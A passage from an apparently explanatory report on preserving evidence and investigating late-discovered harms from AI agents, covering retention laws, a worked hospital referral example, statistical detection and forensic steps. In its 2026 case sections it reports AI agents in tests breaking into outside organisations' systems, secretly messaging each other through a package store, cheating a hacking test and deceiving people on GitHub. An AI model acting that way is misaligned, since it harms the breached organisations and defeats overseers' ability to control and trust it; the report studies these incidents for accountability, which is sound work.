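For the patient of 10 March, the three-year period might not start until the audit. By then, a provider that kept logs only for the six-month minimum could have deleted the log 71 days earlier. Six months is also far shorter than the final limits, which are ordinarily 10 years and 25 years for latent injuries.

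The directive covers manufacturers, so a claim that the hospital used the agents carelessly usually falls under national law. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped with such claims. Courts could have ordered the disclosure and preservation of evidence about high-risk systems, and presumed in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement. The preservation power would have been especially useful for late harms, since a patient who suspected something in July could have asked a court to stop the hospital's deletions.

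### State laws in the United States

California's employment rules come closest to setting a retention period designed for delayed complaints. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep employment records for four years, twice as long as before. These records include the inputs and outputs of automated decision systems, and data used to customise a system for the employer. The four years start when the record is made or when the employer takes the related personnel action, whichever is later. Once an employer learns of a formal complaint, it must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

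Counting from the later date matters for an agent that stores notes. Suppose a recruitment agent stored a note about a type of CV in February, and an employer rejected an applicant because of that note in December. If the note counts as data for that decision, the four years for keeping it would start in December rather than February. The rule would also have covered the hospital's 273 days, but it protects job applicants and employees, not patients.

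The laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, deal mostly with catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of these models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. These incidents include the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model, where either leads to death or injury. A missing word in a referral letter is not this kind of incident. A developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the full version for five years, but SB 53 sets no retention period for ordinary users' prompts and outputs.

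New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required them to keep records of their safety tests for as long as a model was in use, plus five years, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

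Colorado's 2024 AI law covered consequential decisions in areas such as healthcare, housing and employment. As enacted, it required deployers to assess the impact of each high-risk system and to keep the assessments and related records for at least three years after they last deployed it. The state postponed the law in 2025 and then began rewriting it again, so the 2024 text is useful as an example of what such a law can require but not as a guide to current duties. Counting the three years from the end of use is sensible for harms that surface late. But an impact assessment records what a deployer, such as a hospital, expected from its AI agents, and investigators would still need logs to find out what the agents did.

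### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Lawmakers wrote these rules for many purposes, including reconstruction, but flight recorders are used almost entirely for reconstruction. American rules require an airliner's flight data recorder to keep at least the last 25 hours of operation. After a serious accident, the operator must remove the recorder and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if investigators ask.

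Such a short period works because a crash is obvious, but it sometimes fails. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the aircraft landed safely. Its cockpit voice recorder held only two hours, and nobody stopped it in time, so it recorded over the conversation that investigators wanted. Congress responded later that year by requiring 25-hour recorders. Even 25 hours would be too short for a harm that takes months to notice.

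Cars with automated driving have a more selective recorder. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to record when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, when it performs an emergency manoeuvre and when it detects a collision. Each entry has a time and, where relevant, a reason. An investigator can usually tell from these entries whether the driver or the system was in control. An equivalent for the hospital would show which agent acted on each referral and when a human intervened, without storing the letters.

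Under German road traffic law, data on whether the driver or the automated system was in control must be deleted after six months to protect the driver's privacy, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The hospital had no comparable event in March that could have extended the retention period.

### An independent investigator

Aviation also has investigators who are separate from the airlines, the manufacturers and the regulator. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fills this role and can demand records and testimony. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposed similar oversight for algorithms in *The Dangers of Faulty, Biased, or Malicious Algorithms Requires Independent Oversight* (2016). He wanted experts to review plans in advance, monitor systems in use and analyse failures afterwards. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The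 Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems should carry an equivalent of the flight data recorder.

In the neighbouring field of cybersecurity, the American government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major intrusions, but the board could not compel anyone to hand over records. In 2024 it reported on hackers who had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read government email. The State Department had discovered the intrusion with the help of detailed logs, for which Microsoft charged extra at the time. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key, and it had said earlier that it no longer had logs that might have shown the theft. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

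This case supports giving investigators legal powers, but a subpoena would not have recovered logs that Microsoft no longer had. Investigators of late-surfacing harms therefore also need a retention rule that applies before an investigation starts, as flight recorder rules do.

In the European Union, Article 75a of the amended Act lets the Commission's AI Office enter business premises, copy records, demand explanations and order an operator to retain data, but only for some AI systems. These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A hospital using a system that one company built on another's model would normally deal with a national authority instead. The AI Office also investigates whether someone broke the Act, whereas an accident investigator looks for causes even when everyone complied.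 The note and the faulty summary might together have delayed patients without anyone breaking the Act.

Cost is a serious objection to a new body. The NTSB has about 400 staff for a field in which accidents are fairly rare and easy to count. AI agents carry out enormous numbers of tasks, and many harms will never be clearly linked to one of them. An investigator would have to be selective, perhaps taking only cases that involve deaths, many victims or an unfamiliar type of failure. The hospital's 20 patients might count as many victims, but a single late diagnosis probably would not qualify.

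Companies would also object to revealing system prompts, model details and security measures. The AI Act already requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, and investigators could examine a model on the developer's premises without taking a copy. But other hospitals can't learn from findings that nobody publishes. A sensible compromise would be to publish the cause of the failure and the recommended repair, while withholding details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

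Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because patients have usually not agreed to let an investigator read their letters. American aviation law offers a partial model, since it bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit recordings but lets it release transcripts of the relevant parts. Investigators of AI harms could similarly read the letters under strict controls and publish only short, anonymous extracts.

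American law bars the NTSB's conclusions about cause from civil claims for damages but allows the underlying facts. This encourages companies and staff to speak openly. Under a similar rule for AI, however, an injured patient would have to pay for a second analysis of the same evidence, and few patients could afford to replay three agents. A better rule might keep witness statements out of court but give patients access to the logs and test results.

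### The periods compared

| Record | Keeper | Period | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs, AI Act | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system, for logs under their control | At least 6 months | Not stated, presumably the creation of each entry |
| Technical documentation, AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | 10 years | The system first reaches the market or enters service |
| Data under a retention order, AI Act | Operator supervised by the AI Office | As ordered | The AI Office's order |
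| Incident documentation, code of practice | Signatory with a systemic-risk model | At least 5 years | A serious incident |
| Evidence for a claim, Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, with no fixed duty to keep it | Claims possible for 3 years, within a final limit of 10 years or 25 for latent injury | The claimant's knowledge for the 3 years, the product's arrival on the market for the final limit |
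| Automated decision data, California | Employer | 4 years | Creation of the record or the personnel action, whichever is later |
| Full version of a redacted safety document, SB 53 | Frontier developer | 5 years | Not stated, presumably publication of the redacted version |
| Impact assessments, Colorado's 2024 text | Deployer | At least 3 years | The system's final deployment |
| Flight data, United States | Aircraft operator | The last 25 hours of operation, then at least 60 days after a serious accident | Continuous recording, then the accident |
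| Automated driving data, Germany | Data store in the car | Deletion after 6 months, or after 3 years following an accident | The recording, with an extension if there is an accident |

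## Noticing a late harm and linking it to an AI system

Complete logs don't help the hospital until someone has a reason to open them, and nobody had one between March and November. Someone first had to notice that patients were doing worse than usual, and then someone had to suspect the referral agents. Without the audit, perhaps neither would have happened.

### How late harms come to light

People who complain usually know what happened to them but not why. Suppose the patient of 10 March waited until June for her appointment. She has never seen the referral letter, so she doesn't know that it contained the word "urgent", and nobody has told her that an AI agent ranked it. She will probably blame a busy hospital. The clerk who reads her complaint can't tell the cause either, because her wait looks much like any other long wait.

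An outside victim may know more, particularly a company with its own security logs. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems before OpenAI (2026) traced it to its own models. But victims can also miss an intrusion, and a stranger may be the first to notice it. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers found traces of OpenAI's agents on Vanderbilt University's public statistics page. The agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, leaving their search queries and one user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

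An audit of outcomes counts harms across many people, so it can detect a problem even when each case looks ordinary. A search of old logs starts instead with the AI system's actions, and can find a fault that nobody has yet connected with a harm. But the logs must still exist, and whoever searches them has to know roughly what to look for.

### Cases from 2026

Most of the late discoveries that became public in 2026 concern AI companies' own tests and training. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 evaluation runs. According to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared several such incidents, Anthropic found that its models had reached the live systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. None of the three had noticed before Anthropic notified them on 27 July.

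The Australian case took longer. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said that OpenAI's agents broke into a government health data portal in June. He said the company discovered this in August and reported it on 10 September by email to a general government inbox (Reuters, 25 September, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). Mediafax's *OpenAI investighează „zeci” de cazuri în care agenții săi IA au acționat*, a Romanian summary of BBC reporting, identifies the site as Medicare's, the public health insurance scheme, and mentions access to private files.

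| Case | Action | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Late July, in a search of old test runs | 27 July to the victims, 30 July to the public |
| Google's Gemini, in a test | May | No public date | Google confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki with messages | By June | Moderators were deleting pages in June | Outside researchers on 4 September, OpenAI on 5 September |
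| OpenAI's agents enter the Medicare portal | June | August, by OpenAI | 10 September to the government, 23 September to the public |

In most of these cases, only the month of the earliest action is public, so the delays are given as ranges. Anthropic told the victims 88 to 117 days after the earliest action, and OpenAI emailed the Australian government after 72 to 101 days. In the Medicare case, 10 to 40 of those days came after OpenAI had found the activity. A faster way of telling victims would have shortened that part of the delay, but better detection would not have.

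In most of these cases, the harm was discovered late rather than slow to develop, so an earlier alarm could have helped. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, AI agents began deceiving people on the software platform GitHub on 25 July. Three days later, a routine security monitor flagged unusual traffic leaving a research system, and staff contained the activity in about an hour. That kind of monitor would not have helped the hospital, because no unusual traffic left the building.

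Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta searched for similar behaviour because of the Hugging Face incident. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached might still not know about the breaches.

Anthropic could look back to April because it had kept its own test records, including the models' full reasoning. An ordinary customer's records from April might have expired. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to pick one important agent workflow and ask which of its records would still be available 90 days later, though 90 days might have been just too short in the Anthropic case.

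### OpenAI's search of its old logs

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion uncovered other incidents, and the company began a wider review. By mid-September it had found roughly two dozen incidents in which its agents acted in undesirable ways, according to one person briefed on the matter, quoted by Reuters. OpenAI expected the review to take months. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* puts the data at roughly 50 petabytes. A single computer reading one gigabyte per second would need 19 months to read that much.

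TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. That figure isn't comparable with the two dozen incidents, since one incident can affect many organisations and a notice doesn't necessarily mean that a break-in succeeded. Some incidents were minor, such as unwanted messages on public websites. In others, the agents posted a total of 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded or made.

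Outsiders found many of the incidents first. The German wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years before the agents arrived. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective counted roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI's staff had learned of the agents and shut them down. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not made the episode public.

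Accounts of the internal review differ. Reuters reported that company lawyers had discouraged the Hugging Face investigators from extending their work to other incidents, but OpenAI denied it. Either way, a company that searches its own logs decides how widely to search and when to announce the results. Outside researchers control neither decision, and they can find only what the agents left in public.

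How well a search works depends on what the searchers already know. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a review of old records using automated monitors tuned to detect the kinds of behaviour the company had just seen. This tuning should help find more of the same behaviour, but it would help the hospital as little as a misuse classifier would, because a missing word involves no misconduct.

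People can also see a warning sign and fail to recognise it. OpenAI says that one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board in late May, but that the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the board or what it meant. If a nurse at the hospital had remarked in April that the clinic's urgent patients were getting odd dates, someone would still have had to tell whoever ran the agents.

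Until September, OpenAI had no settled rule for when to publish such findings. After the wiki report, it admitted that there was no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training, evaluation and use (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). On 16 September, it introduced a new reporting process and disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

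### What incident databases contain

In November the hospital's investigators might search public incident databases to find out whether anyone else had trouble with a summariser that drops words. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe a database that specialises in agents. They collected 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a link to a public source and a supporting quotation. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve any support.

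The registry separates events in which a real person or organisation suffered consequences from those in which researchers showed only that such consequences were possible. It also records how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
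| A vulnerability reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| A demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38 per cent) involve real harm. This percentage depends on which failures become public, so it doesn't measure how often agent failures hurt somebody. Security researchers publish many vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them, whereas a failure without an attacker usually becomes public because it did damage. If researchers had published half as many vulnerabilities, the percentage would have been higher without any change in the agents.

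Kumar and colleagues also warn against using the registry to calculate a failure rate, because it doesn't cover the many agent runs in which nothing went wrong. Its largest single source is one independent researcher's website. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24 per cent involved real harm, but this rises to 40 per cent when the ten largest sources are excluded. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect and how they classify it.

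Their figures on autonomy illustrate the danger. In those 336 records, real harm occurred in 54 per cent of the cases with fully autonomous agents and 8 per cent of those with simple assistants. This gap is weaker evidence against autonomy than it looks, because most of the assistant records are vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm whatever the system. When the researchers gave every group in the full registry the same mix of disclosure types, the shares with real harm were 45 per cent for fully autonomous systems and 42 per cent for assistants.

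Late harms are especially likely to be missing from the registry. Under the illustrative distribution used earlier for retention periods, only 41 per cent of harms lead to an investigation within six months. This registry closed on 5 September 2026, so on that distribution it would contain at most 41 per cent of the harms from actions in early March. The hospital's case could not enter the registry until someone published it.

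Databases also disagree about what counts as harm. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classifies the event as a hazard, with no harm so far, even though its title mentions security breaches. The OECD monitor uses AI to generate the explanations for its classifications from news articles. Dates can be uncertain too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, inferred the date of the Hugging Face attack from the victim's account.

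A database is still useful for finding a similar case. If another hospital had reported the same fault in the same version of the summariser, the investigators would have a good hypothesis on the first day. They could conclude very little from finding no such report.

### Detecting harm from a count

Relative risk (RR) is the rate in the group that may have been exposed to a cause, divided by the rate in a comparison group. The hospital's audit found 60 late diagnoses among 2,000 patients in the first group and 40 among 2,000 in the second, so the relative risk is 3 per cent ÷ 2 per cent = 1.5.

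Numbers this small vary by chance from year to year, so the hospital needs an interval around the estimate. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the relative risk, which is 0.405. Its standard error is

√(1/60 − 1/2,000 + 1/40 − 1/2,000) ≈ 0.202

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from 0.010 to 0.801. Converted back to relative risks, this is a 95 per cent interval of about 1.01 to 2.23. The interval only just excludes 1, which would mean no difference. The data are about as compatible with a negligible effect as with a doubling of the risk.

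A hospital half the size with the same rates would compare 30 late diagnoses in 1,000 patients with 20 in 1,000. Its relative risk would also be 1.5, but the confidence interval would run from about 0.86 to 2.62. Because this range includes 1, the result would be inconclusive, even if the summariser had harmed patients as often as at the larger hospital. Many clinics and small hospitals that use AI agents will be in this position.

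If four such hospitals pooled their counts, they would have 120 late diagnoses in 4,000 patients against 80 in 4,000, and the interval would narrow to between 1.13 and 1.98. But each hospital knows only its own diagnoses, and the company that supplies the summariser knows which hospitals use it but not what happened to their patients. Someone would have to combine the two kinds of information.

The audit has to group patients by date of referral, because grouping them by date of diagnosis would spread the excess from six weeks in spring thinly over the rest of the year. It also has to follow both groups for the same length of time. On 20 November the last patients in the affected group had been in the system for 220 days, while those from a year earlier had been in it for well over a year and had more time to receive a diagnosis. Counting only diagnoses made within 220 days of referral corrects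 for this difference.

### Ruling out other explanations

The interval accounts only for chance, not for other changes at the hospital, such as a new scanner or a shortage of specialists. To separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the agents, the hospital can use a comparison group of patients whom the faults could not have affected in the same way.

Suppose the clinic with the troublesome template sends 1,200 of the 2,000 referrals, and its late diagnoses rose from 24 to 44. The other clinics sent 800 patients and had 16 late diagnoses in each year.

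| Patients | A year earlier | Affected weeks | Relative risk | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with the template | 24 of 1,200 | 44 of 1,200 | 1.83 | 1.12 to 3.00 |
| Other clinics | 16 of 800 | 16 of 800 | 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.99 |

The whole excess comes from the clinic with the template. A new scanner or a shortage of specialists would probably have affected all the clinics, so these explanations become less likely. They remain possible, because the other clinics have so few cases that the interval for their relative risk reaches almost 2. The ratio of the two relative risks is 1.83, with an interval from 0.79 to 4.26, so chance could still account for the difference between the clinics.

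Dates provide a separate check. If the faults caused the excess, it should begin with patients referred on or after 3 March, when the new summariser arrived, and end after 14 April, when the clinic abandoned its template. A problem at the clinic, such as an inexperienced doctor, would have to start and stop on the same days to produce the same pattern. The check is stronger when several hospitals receive a new version on different dates and an excess follows each time.

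However, the hospital can't use dates to separate the effects of its two faults. Around 520 patients would have arrived in the eleven days when the ranking agent's note was the only fault, and about ten of them would have received a late diagnosis even without it. If the note alone raised the rate to 3 per cent, the hospital would expect about five more late diagnoses, a difference that can easily arise by chance.

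An auditor who tried many periods until one showed an excess could easily have found 60 against 40 by luck. If the hospital makes 20 independent comparisons and nothing is wrong, the chance that at least one interval excludes 1 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The result is far more convincing if the auditor took the period from the summariser's change log before looking at any diagnoses, so a list of version dates is worth keeping even where the logs themselves have expired.

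### The practice in drug safety

Regulators of medicines have dealt with late harms for decades. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in babies around 1960, many countries set up systems through which doctors report suspected side effects. The defects were so unusual that a few doctors could recognise a pattern from their own patients. It is harder to notice that a drug is causing a disease that is already common. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, went on the American market in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 over heart attacks and strokes. A single heart attack in an older patient gives a doctor little reason to suspect a painkiller, just as a single late diagnosis gives little reason to suspect an AI agent. A randomised trial provided the evidence that led to the withdrawal, and even there the added risk became apparent only after about 18 months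 of treatment.

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a medicine, so they look for disproportionate reporting. They calculate the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular side effect, and divide it by the share for all other drugs. The hospital could do this with complaints. If 16 of 40 complaints from the clinic's patients concerned long waits, against 40 of 200 from everyone else, the ratio would be 40 per cent ÷ 20 per cent = 2. In 2001 Evans, Waller and Davis, who developed the method for British data, defined a signal as a ratio of at least 2, based on at least three reports and passing a statistical test.

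A signal is only a reason to investigate. In 1999, American authorities suspended RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, after about 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants. Comparative studies then confirmed the link. Reports alone could have misled them, because publicity makes people report more.

This system works partly because doctors name the drug in their reports, and for a vaccine often the batch. A patient who complains about a late appointment doesn't name the summariser's version, and may not know that a summariser was used. The hospital could easily fix this by recording each agent's version in the patient's file. Anyone counting diagnoses could then group them by version, as a regulator groups reactions by batch.

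### AI harms that outcome data revealed

Researchers have found some harms in this way, though from older kinds of AI than language-model agents. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan (2019) studied a widely used American algorithm that selected patients for extra medical care. They compared its scores with patients' later health and found that, at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm predicted medical costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No single decision would have revealed the problem, because each score was a reasonable prediction of cost.

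In a more recent study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopy. When doctors worked without the system, the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the system and lost some of their skill. But their workload or the mix of patients may also have changed, and the study had no unaffected centres for comparison. It measured the detection of growths rather than later cancers, which would take years to appear.

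In both studies the researchers already suspected an AI system and looked for its effects. The hospital's auditors start with the diagnoses and have to work back to a cause, which is harder. Anyone who wants to detect such harms earlier can follow the researchers' example and schedule a comparison of outcomes whenever a new version comes into use.

### The chance that one patient was a victim

The estimate is about 20 extra late diagnoses, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 39. A patient among the 60 diagnosed late will want to know whether her diagnosis is one of the extra 20.

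Call the risk with the fault R₁ and the risk without it R₀. Of all the harm in the exposed group, the part that would not otherwise have happened is (R₁ − R₀)/R₁. Dividing top and bottom by R₀ gives the usual formula for the probability of causation:

(RR − 1)/RR = (1.5 − 1)/1.5 = 1/3

In the hospital this is 20 out of 60. The formula gives more than one half only when the relative risk is above 2. At the ends of the interval for the relative risk, it would give about 1 per cent and 55 per cent.

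For the figure to apply to a particular patient, several assumptions have to hold:

- The previous year's patients show what would have happened without the faults.
- The faults never spared anyone a late diagnosis.
- A patient whom the faults harmed would otherwise have avoided a late diagnosis altogether.
- The patient is typical of the 60.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have criticised the formula since the 1980s. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988), they distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from all the cases in which the exposure played a part. The second group can be much larger, because an exposure may bring forward a harm that would have come anyway. If a poison shortened every life by a year, everyone would still die, so the relative risk of death over a lifetime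 would be 1. The formula would then give a probability of zero, even though the poison had contributed to every death.

Similarly, at the hospital, some of the 40 patients who would have received a late-stage diagnosis anyway may have received it three months later and lost three months of treatment. The audit counts them as part of the normal rate. If the delay left 15 of them worse off, the faults harmed 35 of the 60 patients, more than half.

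When the agents moved one patient down the queue, they moved others up, and some of those patients may have been diagnosed earlier as a result. Suppose the faults caused 30 late diagnoses and prevented 10. The audit would find the same net excess of 20, but the probability of causation among the 60 would be 30 out of 60, or one half.

Either complication makes one third too low an estimate. Tian and Pearl (2000) calculated the range of probabilities consistent with the data when the comparison between the groups is sound but faults may also prevent harm to some people. At the hospital's rates, the average probability among the 60 could be anywhere from one third to one. Some American courts had accepted the inference that a relative risk below 2 makes a cause less likely than not in an individual case, and Greenland (1999) objected to this in particular. From these figures, neither the patients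 nor the hospital can establish whether a fault more likely than not caused any particular patient's harm.

The answer also depends on how the patients are grouped. For the 44 late-diagnosed patients from the clinic with the template, the formula gives 20 out of 44, or 45 per cent. For the 16 from the other clinics, it gives zero. Both figures are correct averages for their groups, and the one third for the whole hospital is their weighted average.

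A patient's own records would narrow the group further. If her letter never contained the word "urgent", the summariser can't have delayed her by dropping it. If the letter contained the word and the summary didn't, she belongs to a much smaller group, where the relative risk may be well above 2.

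## Reconstructing what happened

The audit gives the hospital a count, a clinic and a range of dates, but nobody yet knows what the agents did in those six weeks. The investigators should work in the following order, because the early steps protect evidence that the later ones need:

1. Stop deletion.
2. Establish what the investigators can reach.
3. Collect first whatever will disappear first.
4. Verify the records.
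5. Align the clocks.
6. Build a timeline.
7. List the gaps.

### Stopping deletion

The hospital keeps logs for only six months, so it loses another day's records each day it delays. The surviving logs date from after both faults had ended, but the investigators need them for comparison because they record how the agents treated the same clinic's letters without the old template. Backups may also hold older logs that the live system has deleted, but only until someone overwrites them.

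The agents themselves can destroy evidence. The ranking agent's note is still in its memory in November, but the agent could reword it or merge it with another note while handling the next referral. The hospital should copy the memory before the agent runs again and, on the same day, write to its software supplier and the model provider asking them to keep any records they still have.

Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping an attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, from 20 July OpenAI's responders disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts and reinstalled compromised machines. Reinstalling a machine erases any data that nobody has copied. Two weeks earlier, after a related break-in, the company had taken a compromised server offline and preserved its storage before bringing up a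 replacement. The hospital can easily preserve evidence first, because both of its faults stopped doing damage in April.

### Levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise investigations by what the investigator can obtain, because this limits what anyone can collect, preserve, analyse and report.

The model's owner typically has white-box access, which covers the inside of the model and its history, including its weights, training data and the process that produced it. An organisation that uses someone else's model usually has grey-box access, which covers logs, prompts, document stores, tool calls and settings, but not the weights or training data. A regulator often starts with black-box access, which covers only inputs, outputs, timing and other behaviour visible from outside.

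These levels describe the evidence available, not the organisation investigating, so a regulator that obtains a company's logs moves from black-box to grey-box. Access is often incomplete. For example, an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model provider links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm finds that a suspicious document in its own store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator can demonstrate the harmful pattern but can't tell whether it came from the model or its inputs.

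More access doesn't automatically make a finding more reliable. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that the techniques for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. A provider that uses them after an incident is also investigating itself.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers usually collect the contents of memory before disks and archives, a sequence known as the order of volatility. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-layer equivalent for AI systems, starting with the layer that disappears fastest.

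| Layer | For the patient of 10 March, on 20 November |
|---|---|
| 1. Working memory of the AI chips | Gone, probably within seconds |
| 2. The assembled input | Gone, unless the software logged it |
| 3. Requests and tool calls in transit | Gone, unless something captured them |
| 4. Memory of the computers running the agents | Gone since the next restart at the latest |
| 5. Logs | Available if the retention period is long enough |
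| 6. Document stores | Today's guidelines, plus any older versions the hospital saved |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | The note, possibly reworded since February |
| 8. Model weights | With the provider, if it kept the old summariser |
| 9. Training data and history | With the provider |

When a harm surfaces late, nobody can collect the first four layers, and any surviving traces of them are in the logs. The hospital should adapt the order for collecting the remaining layers to its own circumstances. The agent's memory is listed below the logs, but the memory could change with the next referral, while the logs expire on a known date. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a first scaffold, which nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations.

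The most durable layers of evidence are often the most informative about the cause, but the company that developed the model usually keeps them. The short-lived layers are often available only to someone who set up recording in advance. As a result, the party first harmed often can't get the evidence that would best explain the harm.

Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026. It could investigate what the intruders had done on its servers, but OpenAI had the records of why they did it. The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. According to OpenAI, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

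The hospital case only partly fits the observation. The provider holds the information that would explain the summariser's fault, but the best evidence about the note is in the hospital's own systems. The patient can't get access to either without help.

### What three parties could learn about the hospital case

Suppose the hospital kept complete logs for a year, and the provider deleted its copies of the summariser's inputs and outputs after 30 days but kept the old model.

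| | Hospital | Model provider | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Grey-box | White-box | Black-box at first |
| **Can still obtain** | The letters, summaries, rankings and bookings, and the note with the record of its origin | Both versions of the summariser, their training data, the change log and the test results | The audit's figures, the hospital's own account, and replies from the current summariser |
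| **Could conclude** | Which summaries lost the word "urgent", and which rankings also received the note | That the new version tends to drop the word, if the hospital supplies the letters, and perhaps which change to the model was responsible | That late diagnoses rose among one clinic's patients |
| **Could not conclude** | Why the new version dropped the word | What the summariser wrote about any particular patient | Whether the agents had anything to do with it |

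The provider has the deepest access to the model but knows the least about the patient, so if it investigated alone, it could confirm a fault without finding out whether that fault had affected anyone. It also couldn't discover the ranking agent's note, because the note never passed through the summariser.

The regulator would have to ask both organisations for records. Testing the current summariser would be a poor substitute, because if a later version had fixed the fault, the regulator might wrongly conclude there had never been one.

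Even with complete logs, none of the three parties could yet claim that the missing word had delayed anyone, because they would first need to test whether it caused a delay.

### Verifying records and aligning clocks

The investigators first check the agents' logs against any commitments made at the time and against records the agents don't control, such as the clinic's copies of its letters.

Before investigators put entries from different logs in order, they need to know which time zone each log uses and whether its clocks change for daylight saving. Suppose the summariser's log uses UTC, the international reference time, and the ranking agent's log uses local time in an EU country that is one hour ahead in winter. On 10 March, a summary logged at 09:05 and a ranking logged at 10:06 are one minute apart. EU clocks go forward an hour on the last Sunday in March, in the middle of the affected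 six weeks. If the investigators kept subtracting only one hour after that, they would place every later ranking an hour after its true time.

Clocks can also run fast or slow. The booking agent's log and the calendar both record each booking, so the difference between their times shows how far apart the clocks were. If the calendar was 20 seconds ahead on 3 March and 62 seconds ahead on 14 April, it gained an average of one second a day, so it was about 27 seconds ahead on 10 March. This estimate assumes that the calendar drifted steadily and that nobody reset it in between, which the investigators can check with a few more bookings.

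Some events can be put in order even when their timestamps are wrong. If the provenance record shows that a ranking used a particular summary, the summary must have come before the ranking.

### Building the timeline and listing the gaps

Each entry in the timeline needs a source, a time with a margin of error, and a label showing whether somebody recorded the event or the investigators inferred it. For the patient of 10 March, the log records the summary, the ranking and the booking. The claim that no clinician reviewed the ranking before the booking is inferred from the absence of an entry and should be labeled as an inference.

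In the list of gaps, the investigators should state what is missing, why, and which conclusion it could change. For example, the clinic may have phoned in April to ask for an earlier date, but the hospital doesn't log such calls. A call wouldn't change what the summariser did in March, but it could mean that the hospital had a chance to correct the mistake. If the logging software was down on a day when 50 patients passed through the system, the investigators should list those patients as unknown, not as unaffected.

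### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to exchange messages through a store of software packages. Together they looked for ways to cheat the test, which led them to attack Hugging Face.

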